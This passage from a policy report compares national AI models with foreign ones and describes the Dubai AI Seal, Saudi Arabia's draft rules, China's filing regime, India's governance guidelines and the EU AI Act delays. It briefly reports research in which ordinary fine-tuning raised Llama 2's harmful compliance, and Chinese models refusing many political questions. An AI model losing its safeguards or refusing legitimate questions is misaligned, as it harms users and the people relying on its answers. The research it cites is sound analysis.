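| ALLaM | SDAIA, then the Saudi state-backed company Humain | Llama 2 for some versions, from scratch for others | Nvidia | Humain Chat, August 2025 |
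| Sarvam | Sarvam AI, with IndiaAI support | Mistral for Sarvam-M; later models from scratch | Nvidia | Models with 30 and 105 billion parameters, February 2026 |
| Param2 | BharatGen, an Indian research consortium | From scratch | Nvidia | 17 billion parameters, February 2026 |
| EuroLLM | European universities and companies, with EU funding | From scratch | Nvidia | 22 billion parameters, late 2025 |

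All of these models depend on American chip designers. If the US government stopped the supply, the models would keep running on chips already installed, but their developers would struggle to train larger ones or serve more people. Some also depend on foreign models. K2 Think, a reasoning model that MBZUAI and G42 released in September 2025, was built on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba.

A domestic model does not have to specialize in the domestic language. Abu Dhabi's institute trained the first Falcon models mostly on English web pages, although it had released an Arabic model called Noor in 2022. (Albous and Anouze credit Noor to a Saudi university, apparently by mistake.) The original Jais training data contained 395 billion tokens, of which 116 billion were Arabic. Developers add English partly because good Arabic text is scarce and partly because much of what a model learns in one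 language carries over to another.

Arabic models also leave out many Gulf residents, including the foreign workers whom job quotas exclude. Millions of these residents speak Hindi, Urdu, Bengali or Malayalam. Inception and MBZUAI have adapted Llama 3 for Hindi as well, so a foreign team has done some of the work India wants to do at home.

### Whether domestic models do better

Large foreign models have mostly outperformed domestic ones in independent comparisons. Fajri Koto and colleagues built ArabicMMLU (2024) from 14,575 questions in school exams across the Arab world, so it did not favour American material as a translated test might. GPT-4 answered 72.5 percent correctly, and the best Arabic-centred model, a version of Jais, answered 62.3 percent. AraTrust, another 2024 benchmark, has 522 questions on topics including truthfulness, privacy and illegal activity. GPT-4 again came first,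 while smaller versions of Jais and AceGPT, an Arabic adaptation of Llama 2, struggled to reach 60 percent.

Indian results were similar. Sshubam Verma and colleagues tested more than 40 models on MILU (2024), a set of roughly 80,000 questions in 11 Indian languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, a little over 70 percent. Models fine-tuned for particular Indian languages scored only slightly better than chance.

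Model size explains part of this. GPT-4 was far more expensive than Jais, and a fairer test would compare models that a ministry could run on the same hardware. Local models look better in such comparisons. In AraDiCE (2024), a benchmark on Arabic dialects, Jais and AceGPT beat multilingual open models on dialect tasks. Falcon's developers report that their 34-billion-parameter Arabic model outscored versions of Llama and Qwen twice its size. But a model's efficiency for its size matters little to a patient who wants a correct answer. The independent comparisons are also two years old, and both groups of models have improved since.

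Training an open foreign model further on local text is often enough. SDAIA's own researchers added Arabic tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and found that they could then teach it Arabic this way while preserving its English. Sarvam reported that Sarvam-M scored 20 percent higher on average than its Mistral base in Indian-language tests. Further training can also change how a model answers political questions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained China's DeepSeek R1 on about 40,000 prompts so that it would answer questions that Beijing censors.

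Adapting an existing model can make it less safe, however. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an ordinary set of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. Anyone who adapts a model to a new language should therefore repeat the safety tests in that language and in English. Singh and Sengupta write that later updates and links to outside services can gradually make a sovereign model dependent on foreign companies again. They think India lacks a coordinated way to manage updates, correct bias and monitor models in use.

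Governments still have good reasons to train a model from scratch. The work builds expertise, and a country with its own engineers can cope better if foreign companies stop releasing open models. Governments should present these arguments openly as industrial policy, since they don't follow from a duty to treat speakers of Arabic or Hindi fairly.

That duty most clearly supports spending on resources every developer can use, such as local-language text, dialect recordings and public tests. Subsidizing domestic models is reasonable where commercial developers neglect a language. A purchasing preference for domestic models is harder to defend, because a ministry could instead set a minimum score in the relevant language and buy any model that reaches it. Requiring a domestic model would make sense on fairness grounds only if it served people better than every foreign alternative, and none of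 these comparisons supports that.

### Cultural fit and political control

Phrases such as "national identity" can refer to both cultural fit and political control. A model fits a culture if it reflects how people there live and doesn't needlessly offend them. For example, it wouldn't suggest wine to a Kuwaiti who asks for a Ramadan menu. Political control means that the government decides what people can learn about its own conduct.

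China's standard combines national values with ordinary safety. Its first group of risks, headed "socialist core values", includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, as well as "harming the national image". Companies should also have a bank of at least 500 questions that their models must not refuse, covering subjects such as the country's political system, history and beliefs, so they can't comply by refusing to discuss China at all.

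In a 2026 study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones in English, so a shortage of frank Chinese-language training data can't fully explain the gap. A rule about culture would not require models to refuse these political questions.

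Researchers face the same problem when they write safety tests. Yasser Ashraf and colleagues created 5,799 questions for the Arab world in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024). They judged answers on controversial topics twice, from a government's viewpoint and from an opposition's, because an answer that looks safe to one side can look harmful to the other. A regulator who uses only the government's viewpoint will count criticism of the government as a safety failure.

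Democracies face this temptation too. In February 2024 Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer when asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and a minister said the answer broke Indian law. Within days the IT ministry told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models, but it dropped that demand two weeks later. The American order calls for neutrality but singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, so vendors know which kind of bias the government objects to most. GSA's June draft left that example out. The order also allows a partisan answer when the user asks for one.

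Building models domestically can make political control easier, much as storing data domestically does. A company that relies on the state for chips, money and customers will find it hard to refuse when an official asks it to change a model's answer. Singh and Sengupta ask whose values a sovereign model should contain, and with what democratic legitimacy. They note that in India, state governments and regional institutions often have authority over language and culture, so a single national standard could override the communities it is meant to protect.

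Publishing the cultural test questions and the answers officials accept would help people tell the two apart. Most governments could publicly defend a question about funeral customs more easily than a list of politicians whom a chatbot may not criticize.

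## How voluntary principles become conditions for doing business

A company can ignore a voluntary principle until it must comply to win a contract, get a permit or keep its customers' trust. Governments create that need through certification, purchasing, or registration and licensing.

In certification, a public or private body checks companies or products against a list of requirements and awards a mark. Companies can decline to apply, so certification puts pressure on them only if customers look for the mark. Government purchasing puts more pressure on companies. Governments in OECD countries spend roughly 13 percent of GDP on goods, services and construction, so a condition in public contracts affects many companies that aren't legally required to comply, though they can still sell to private customers without meeting it. Registration and licensing leave the least choice, because a company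 that doesn't register can't lawfully offer the service to anyone.

Governments can also link these routes. A ministry might publish principles, create a mark for trustworthy companies, tell public bodies to buy only from companies with the mark, and restrict the mark to companies with a local licence. Each step is modest, but together they can exclude a supplier from public contracts without any new law. The final check may also have little to do with the original principles, as happened in Dubai.

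### The federal seal and the Dubai seal

The UAE Government's *AI Ethics Principles & Guidelines* (2022) are non-binding and contain eight principles, including fairness, accountability and robustness. They apply to AI that makes or informs "significant decisions", such as whether to dismiss an employee. For these decisions, the guidelines advise developers to look for bias in their data and operators to let people challenge the outcome. For "critical decisions", such as a verdict in a serious criminal case, they recommend an external audit.

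The same document announced two instruments that could have given the principles some force. The first was a federal seal called UAI, a mixed measure. Its industrial aim was to attract talent and business from around the world to test and develop AI in the UAE, and its protective aim was to reward "safe, efficient, verified AI technology". The second was a set of guidelines on how federal bodies should buy and review AI products. The government's AI Office was still developing both.

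It is unclear whether the federal government ever launched its UAI seal. The seal now in use belongs to the emirate of Dubai. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, part of the Dubai Future Foundation, introduced it on 20 January 2025, according to the Dubai Protocol Department's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launches 'AI Seal'* (2025). The launch statement linked the seal to Dubai's own AI plan and didn't mention UAI. The federal and Dubai bodies share an official, the UAE's AI minister, who is also the foundation's deputy managing director, according to Middle East AI News' *325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal*. But the federal seal was supposed to reward safe technology, while the Dubai seal classifies companies.

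Official descriptions have varied on how compulsory the Dubai seal is. At the launch, the centre said that companies must have it to become partners in "the UAE and Dubai government projects". The law firm Baker McKenzie thought it was unclear whether federal bodies or the other emirates would recognize it. In May 2025, *UAE goes AI* (Varghese, 2025) described participation as voluntary, but Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with first batch of companies* presented the seal as mandatory for government AI projects in Dubai.

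In October 2025 Dubai's finance department urged government bodies to give AI service and consultancy contracts only to companies with the seal. A public body that hired a company without the seal could argue that it had ignored advice rather than broken a rule, although the announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*, also uses the words "directive" and "requirement". Suppliers would find it harder to treat the seal as optional, because the department told public bodies to inform AI companies that they need it.

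### What the Dubai seal measures

The launch statement describes an evaluation in "six key areas" but lists only four items. The list reaches six if current and future projects count as two items and public and private partnerships count as another two. *Dubai AI Seal* (2025), the scheme's official page from the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, adds the company's contribution to Dubai's economy, and Middle East AI News reports two further criteria.

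| Criterion | Where it appears | Does it test an AI system's safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to operate in Dubai | Launch statement | No |
| Nature of activities and services | Launch statement | No |
| Number of AI specialists employed | Launch statement | No |
| Current and future projects | Launch statement | No, though past projects may hint at reliability |
| Public and private partnerships | Launch statement | No |
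| Contribution to Dubai's AI economy | Official page | No |
| Product maturity | Middle East AI News | Indirectly at most |
| Research and development in the UAE | Middle East AI News | No |

The economic criterion determines which of six tiers (E, D, C, B, A and S) a company is placed in, with tier S for those that have the highest impact on Dubai's AI economy. A company applies online, the centre's staff classify it by business activity, and it receives a seal with a serial number that customers can check. According to Baker McKenzie, applicants state on the form whether they develop AI libraries for other programmers, sell software as an AI product, or only use AI within another product.

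The published criteria don't require applicants to test for safety, bias or security, or to submit the results of such tests. The centre's staff may ask about them privately, but the criteria alone give applicants no reason to commission any. According to the official page, the scheme aims to speed the growth of Dubai's AI industry and assures buyers that holders actually provide AI technology, which is useful to verify.

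Officials and companies that hold the seal describe it more generously. The finance department's director general linked it to the highest standards of "efficiency, governance, and innovation". In Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*, the chief executive of InnovaSense, which holds the seal, calls it "the gold standard for ethical and human-centric AI". A hospital manager who read this could easily conclude that someone had checked InnovaSense's software for ethical problems, but the published criteria don't require such a check.

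The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws, does have a scheme for assessing systems. Its 2024 certification framework covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data, and supports compliance with the zone's data protection law. But the finance department's call to public bodies mentions only the AI Seal.

### Two suppliers and one contract

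Suppose Dubai's housing department wants software to rank applications for housing aid. A Toronto company sells a system that did well when an independent laboratory tested it for errors and bias, but the company has no Dubai licence. A Dubai company has a licence and a similar product that nobody outside the company has tested.

1. The Toronto company can't apply for the seal without a Dubai licence. It couldn't have won the contract before the seal existed either, because a 2020 Dubai law restricts government contracts to companies licensed and registered in the UAE.
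2. The Dubai company passes the activity check because it develops and sells AI software.
3. Its 15 AI engineers, two current projects and partnership with a local bank all count in its favour.
4. The centre assigns it a tier. A small company might get only an E or a D, but the finance department asked for a seal, not a minimum tier.
5. The housing department can now hire the Dubai company. The missing test results haven't come up at any stage.

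The Toronto company could open a licensed office in Dubai and apply. Foreign ownership is no obstacle, since the American company IBM was among the first in tier S, along with the Emirati telecoms group e&. But the laboratory results would still not count under the published criteria, and a new office with three employees would add little to Dubai's economy.

The 2022 guidelines would favour the Toronto company. They define decisions about housing aid as significant and advise developers to test for the kind of bias that the laboratory looked for. Dubai has therefore made public money conditional on a seal that covers safety less fully than the federal government's voluntary advice. The housing department could still demand test results in its own tender, but the supplier with the best results would already have been excluded.

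The licence rule serves a legitimate purpose by giving Dubai's courts and inspectors a local company to deal with if something goes wrong, but the 2020 law already achieved much of this by requiring a UAE licence. An AI company licensed only in Abu Dhabi satisfies that law but can't get the seal under its published terms, so the finance department's request may also exclude Emirati companies.

The centre could require a summary of test results for any product a company sells to government, and accept results from competent laboratories anywhere. This would fix the largest gap and let the centre keep its economic tiers.

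### Whether a seal helps buyers

The best argument for the seal is that many products sold as AI are not AI. The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* describes an American shopping app whose founder allegedly advertised advanced AI while workers in the Philippines and Romania did the job by hand. A small public body without an AI engineer might not notice. The seal is free, and its serial number makes it hard to fake. Fintech News describes the seal's purpose as reducing the number of unqualified suppliers.

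Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told The National that the idea was right in a "noisy AI market" but could fail if certification became a box-ticking exercise. By 15 May 2025, 325 companies had applied. This shows demand for a seal that can lead to government contracts, but not that the seal identifies good companies.

Simple probability shows how much a seal can reveal about safety. The chance that a company's product is safe, given that the company has the seal, is

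P(safe | seal) = P(safe) × P(seal | safe) / P(seal).

If companies with safe products are no more likely to get the seal than other applicants, the last two terms cancel and the buyer learns nothing about safety from the seal. If 60 percent of applicants have safe products, so do 60 percent of seal holders. Some of Dubai's criteria may correlate with safety, since a company with 50 AI engineers can test its products more thoroughly than one with two. But the larger company might also release products faster.

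Weak seals can attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, found that websites with a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman argued that a lenient seal is most valuable to companies that can't earn trust in other ways. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did not show this pattern. Dubai's applicants want contracts more than they want to reassure shoppers, so the effect may be weaker there. Still, the study is a good reason to make a seal hard to get before making it compulsory.

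### Saudi Arabia's badges and its draft policy

Saudi Arabia also began with voluntary principles and a reward for following them. SDAIA published its AI Ethics Principles in September 2023. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* lists seven principles: fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. Organizations assess themselves, though SDAIA may measure their commitment and recommend improvements.

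The final version of Saudi Arabia's AI principles added optional registration and "motivational badges" for organizations, according to Lexis Middle East's *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved*. These are separate from the professional badges for AI engineers. LegalcommunityMENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* explains that a badge reflects an organization's commitment to compliance and seems intended to help users identify trustworthy AI. The Saudi badges therefore follow the ethics text more closely than Dubai's tiers do, but they rely largely on self-assessment, which is a weakness.

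SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy, proposed in April 2026, is much stricter. It would apply to public bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals that develop, use or publish AI applications in the Kingdom. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) describes four risk tiers: critical, high, limited, and minimal or negligible. The draft would ban the release of critical-risk systems. Developers of high-risk systems would have to send SDAIA safety reports and technical test results, and wait for its approval before release.

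| Subject | 2023 principles | April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Optional | Required for private entities that develop, operate or deploy AI; renewed every year |
| Named roles | A responsible AI officer and a system assessor | Protection representatives, a system evaluator and an AI office |
| Testing | Self-assessment | Safety tests that SDAIA must accept before the release of high-risk systems |
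| Enforcement | SDAIA may measure commitment and advise | Suspension orders and other measures against providers that don't comply |

Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026) describes the registration duty, which would apply first to large companies and to organizations in high-risk sectors. The new roles are more specific than the old ones. Protection representatives would monitor systems and apply safeguards, the evaluator would carry out periodic reviews, and the AI office would report to SDAIA. Organizations would also have to record incidents, train staff and protect children from harm.

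The draft would require developers to put tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert. Marking every output would be difficult. A developer can hide a durable mark in a photograph, but a two-line text message has little room for one, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can often switch the mark off.

The Toronto company would do better under this draft than under Dubai's seal. If SDAIA classified housing software as high-risk, both companies would have to register and submit test results. The Toronto company already has some results, but the Dubai company would need to commission tests. The summaries of the draft mention no advantage for Saudi companies, although a foreign company could lose time if SDAIA insisted on repeating tests done abroad.

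The reliability of test results depends heavily on who chooses and pays the testers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. SDAIA could copy this design, and it has an extra reason to do so because it both promotes and supervises AI.

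The policy does not appear to be in force. SDAIA closed the consultation on 3 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows no later step. On 8 September 2026, OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) listed the policy as "Proposed or under development" but also marked it as binding. The entry reports "early outcomes", including greater awareness of AI governance, which probably reflect preparatory work. According to CMS, Saudi Arabia has announced no formal process for passing an AI-specific law.

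Later in September SDAIA launched a National AI Risk Management Framework. It gives public bodies and companies a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks, according to Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*. The framework is separate from the April draft policy, and its launch did not mean that the policy had been adopted.

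### China's filings and ethics committees

China has already moved from voluntary principles to binding rules, a change Saudi Arabia is considering. A Chinese expert committee issued governance principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, neither of which was binding. Within two years, the government had introduced binding duties during research and around a product's release.

China's science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures on research ethics review, which took effect in December 2023. Universities, companies and other organizations that do ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee with at least seven members, including some from outside the organization. Outside experts must also check the committee's decision on certain projects, including algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for situations that threaten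 safety or health. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures specifically for AI, under which service centres would review projects for organizations without their own committee.

An ethics committee can stop a dangerous project early, when changing it is cheap. But its members mostly work for or with the organization they review, and they judge a plan rather than a finished product.

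The rules on releasing AI services centre on filing. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. Generative AI services with the same potential influence face a stricter process under the 2023 measures. A company tests its model against the official standard, which covers both safety and political content, and applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the application and passes it to the national authority. Officials can test the model themselves and withhold a filing number, so the process works much like licensing. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed it.

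An application that uses an already filed model through an online connection needs only a simpler local registration. This saves small companies a lot of repeated testing and gives them a reason to build on filed models, which are mostly Chinese. In November 2024 a senior Chinese official told the *Financial Times* that foreign companies such as Apple would face a long and difficult process unless they worked with local partners. Three months later Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China.

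OpenAI and Anthropic are absent from the list of filed services partly because of Chinese rules and partly by their own choice, since they don't offer their models in mainland China. Unlike the Dubai seal, the filing rules require an official to look at the model's answers, and even a Chinese company with a thousand engineers and a large contribution to the economy has to pass this review.

### Preferences in public purchasing

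Some governments openly favour domestic suppliers in public purchasing, without relying on an ethics text. They define "domestic" differently. Dubai goes by the supplier's licence, while others go by the location of its factory or headquarters, or by the share of local content.

| Buyer | Preference | How a foreign company can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | UAE licence by law; AI Seal at the finance department's urging | Obtain a Dubai licence and apply for the seal |
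| Saudi Arabia | Since 2024, generally no contracts with foreign companies whose regional headquarters are elsewhere | Move the regional headquarters to the Kingdom; contracts up to 1 million riyals are exempt |
| China | Since January 2026, a 20 percent price advantage for domestic goods over imported ones | Make the goods in China |
| India | Preference for suppliers with at least 50 percent local content | Do more of the work in India |
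| European Union | No general preference against suppliers from countries with procurement agreements | Bid on equal terms, if covered by an agreement |

China has also combined certification with purchasing, much as Dubai has with its seal. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems, all from Chinese companies. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that government bodies above the township level had to include this standard when buying computers, and that the main criterion was how much of the design, development and production took place in China. Local production may protect a government against foreign sabotage or a sudden embargo, but it doesn't make a chip less likely to have a security flaw.

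The EU's position is changing. Its procurement law guarantees equal treatment only to bidders from countries that have an agreement with the EU, as the EU's top court confirmed in October 2024 in a case brought by a Turkish construction company. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products, but it is not legally binding. The pending cloud proposal would go further by giving credit for European content, though only as a minor criterion.

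European public bodies can also add model AI clauses to their contracts, whether or not the AI Act covers the system. A group of procurement experts updated the clauses in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and cooperate with audits. Buyers can choose whether to use the clauses, which bind the supplier once it signs the contract.

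They also apply equally to domestic and foreign suppliers. If Lisbon's housing department used them to buy the same kind of software, it could ask the Toronto company and a Portuguese rival for the same evidence. Canada has a procurement agreement with the EU, so the Toronto company could bid for the contracts it covers, and its laboratory results would then be useful.

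## How frameworks rank innovation against caution

Seals, tenders and licensing rules settle many cases in advance, but officials still have to decide on products that look useful, might be dangerous and have had little testing. Some governments guide these decisions with a priority clause, which sets out whether to favour economic gain or precaution when the two conflict. India's, from November 2025, reads: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." The best-known clause favouring precaution is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention.

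### One app under two clauses

A phone app that listens to a person's cough and advises whether to get tested for tuberculosis could find many cases early in villages far from a clinic. But if the company has tried it mostly on adults, it might often miss the disease in children, and parents would then trust the wrong result and not take their children to be tested.

A health official can weigh this with simple arithmetic. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing the app, *H* the harm it does if it has this defect, and *p* the probability that it has. On average, release does more good than harm if

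pH < B, or p < B/H.

If the benefit is 100 and the harm 1,000, in any common unit of health, the break-even probability of harm is 10 percent. An official who knew the actual probability would not need a priority clause to decide. But the company's trial supports only a range, say from 4 to 20 percent, which includes the break-even point.

- Under a clause that favours caution, the official approves the app only if even the highest plausible probability is below 10 percent. It is 20, so the app has to wait until the company produces better evidence.
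- Under a clause that favours innovation, the official blocks the app only if even the lowest plausible probability is above 10 percent. It is 4, so the app goes on sale until someone shows that it is more dangerous than that.

The two officials agree on every fact but reach opposite decisions because the clause moves the burden of proof from the company to the regulator. Both would approve the app if a new trial narrowed the range to 4 to 7 percent, and refuse it if the trial narrowed the range to 13 to 20 percent.

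The clause also affects whether that trial takes place. While the app is waiting for approval, the company loses sales every month, so it has a reason to pay for a trial in children. Once the app is on sale, a trial can easily lose the company customers and is less likely to attract new ones, so a regulator or a public hospital will probably have to pay for it.

Officials have a personal reason to be too cautious, and a clause that favours innovation can correct for it. If an official approves a defective tuberculosis-screening app, the families of people it harms will know whom to blame. If the official instead delays a safe app for two years, some people will die of tuberculosis that it would have caught, but nobody will connect their deaths with the delay.

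### India's seven principles

India's IT ministry released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The full text, which the Press Information Bureau published, contains seven principles, or "sutras":

1. Trust is the foundation, and it covers the technology, the companies, their supervisors and the users.
2. People first: humans should keep final control as far as possible.
3. Innovation over restraint.
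4. Fairness and equity, including for marginalized communities.
5. Accountability, according to each company's function, the risk of harm and the care it must take.
6. Understandable by design: users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as this is technically feasible.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability, with safeguards, early warnings and a preference for small, efficient models.

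The third principle presents innovation as a way to reach national goals, including global competitiveness. The clause is only partly about industrial policy, since a government without such a policy might still want villages to have the cough app soon. Under the principle, innovation must also be responsible and should aim to maximize overall benefit while reducing potential harm.

The opening condition, "all other things being equal", is the hardest to interpret. Read literally, it makes the clause a tiebreaker for cases in which expected benefit and harm are equal, which almost never happens. It could also be read more loosely to cover any case in which nobody yet knows which is larger, as with most new products.

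The committee's advice to regulators fits the loose reading better. The committee asks them to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals "unless deemed necessary". But an official who wanted to hold back the cough app could point out that an undiagnosed child's life is under threat. The committee also wanted human oversight in sensitive sectors, and a minister later said that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI, according to the Press Information Bureau.

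The condition is easy to miss in the Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary. Its key takeaways state that the guidelines prioritize innovation over restraint, and the condition appears only further down.

A committee of the Reserve Bank of India wrote all seven sutras for the financial sector. A preference for innovation is safer there because the central bank licenses banks, inspects them and can order them to stop. The maker of a companion chatbot has no comparable supervisor. The same preference therefore leaves the public more exposed outside finance, where gathering the evidence to justify a restriction may take much longer.

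### From the January draft to the November text

India had begun with a different emphasis. A subcommittee published a consultation draft in January 2025, and a second committee, formed that July, turned it into the final guidelines. The Independent Directors Databank (2025) lists the draft's eight principles. According to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, they drew largely on the OECD's principles.

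| Subject | January 2025 draft | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the principles | Largely the OECD, plus Indian industry bodies | The central bank's committee |
| Aim of regulation | To minimize the risk of harm | "Twin goals" of spreading AI's benefits and addressing its risks |
| Innovation | "Inclusive & sustainable innovation" | Innovation over restraint |
| Avoiding harm | "Human-centred values & 'do no harm'" | People first; safeguards under the seventh principle |
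| Privacy | Named in a principle, "privacy & security" | In none of the seven; left to existing law and voluntary measures |
| Coordination | A committee of ministries and a technical secretariat | An AI Governance Group and an expert committee |
| Incident database | Yes, to encourage reporting | Yes, without the threat of penalties |
| Form of regulation | Existing laws; rules for particular activities first, with licensing also discussed | Existing laws; licences and approvals only if necessary |
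| Voluntary commitments | Encouraged | Encouraged with incentives; some may become compulsory |

India's AI governance principles changed far more than the institutions. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes a revision that put less emphasis on minimizing risk and removed much of the OECD's influence. The revision kept the database, the coordinating body and the reliance on existing laws.

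The draft was also less cautious than its central aim suggests. Adgully's *India proposes comprehensive AI governance framework* notes that the subcommittee already wanted regulation only where necessary, because regulation has costs. The law firm Fox Mandal highlights a more surprising argument in the draft, that enabling innovation is itself a way to minimize harm, since legal uncertainty can stop people from innovating. For anyone who accepts this argument, the draft's principle is not far from the final one.

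Readers disagreed about the draft at the time. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought the draft's focus on harm brought India closer to the EU, but warned that voluntary commitments could dilute that focus. The industry group USISPF, in its *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), found the draft light-touch and "not intended to be rigid".

The new clause more likely came from the central bank's report, which appeared in August 2025, between the two texts, than from a change of personnel. The lawyer Rahul Matthan served on the bank's committee and on the second drafting committee. According to Matthan (2025), the drafters agreed unanimously to use the bank's principles with slight changes. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, headed both drafting groups, and at least two other members served on both. The guidelines also list the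 same terms of reference for both groups, including the "global competitiveness of Indian firms".

The committee argued that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that it was too early to impose burdensome rules on a young industry. Ravindran said they had avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption". The ministry's top official likewise said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive rules at this stage, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025).

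At the launch, the government's principal scientific adviser nevertheless called "Do No Harm" the framework's guiding principle, according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*. The phrase was in the draft's list of principles but is not among the seven sutras.

Critics mostly attacked the guidelines' lack of obligations. In an interview for *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (Krishnan, 2025), the lawyer Pawan Duggal pointed out that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring the guidelines. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) found little on liability and suspected that the government mainly wanted a framework to present at its AI summit in February 2026.

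In the guidelines, the committee wrote about the effect of recommendation algorithms on children's mental health, asked for environmentally responsible development and listed market concentration as a source of systemic risk. Urvashi Aneja of the research firm Digital Futures Lab therefore overstated the gaps in telling Krishnan that the guidelines omitted psychological and environmental harms and never discussed market concentration. A stronger objection would have been that the committee proposed so few measures against these problems.

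The government has since created the coordinating body. The committee had called it the AI Governance Group, and the government named it the AI Governance and Economic Group.

### Excellence and trust in the European Union

The European Union has never adopted a general clause that ranks innovation against caution. Its expert group came closest in the 2019 ethics guidelines, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. The experts expected some of these to conflict and told developers to document the trade-offs, and not to go ahead with a system in that form if no trade-off was ethically acceptable.

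The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 put economic and protective aims side by side under the headings "excellence" and "trust". The first covered research centres, skills, help for small companies and a target of more than €20 billion a year in public and private investment, while the second covered legal requirements for high-risk AI. Like the OECD, the Commission expected trust to increase the use of AI. It also expected clear rules to encourage companies to invest. The White Paper gave no general guidance on cases where a rule would protect people but drive investment away.

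The AI Act of 2024 kept both aims. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, restates that it is meant to make the internal market work better, encourage the use of trustworthy and people-centred AI, support innovation, and give strong protection to health, safety and fundamental rights. The market comes first partly because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Act relies mainly on the power to harmonize national rules for the internal market.

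In place of one clause, the Act divides AI by risk and sets the burden of proof for each category.

- Some uses, such as social scoring, are illegal however profitable they might be.
- Providers of high-risk systems must show that they meet the requirements before selling them. This category includes listed uses, such as hiring and exam grading, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or is itself such a product.
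- Chatbots and AI-made content carry transparency duties.
- Most other systems face no check before sale.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which a voluntary code helps them meet. A diagnostic cough app would probably be high-risk, because European law treats diagnostic software as a medical device and usually requires an outside body to assess it. For this product, the EU put caution ahead of innovation.

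### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for regulated products. Nine months before the first date, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sought to delay them. Euronews (2025) reported that systems for analysing CVs or assessing loan applications might not face the full rules until December 2027.

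The Commission wanted the duties to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, with final deadlines that would apply even if the standards were never ready. Members of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. They adopted this position by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Parliament (2026) approved the version agreed with member states on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

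| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | From 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
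| AI literacy | Companies ensure that staff know enough | Governments encourage it | Companies support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Registration of systems in high-risk fields that providers judge not to be high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with less information |
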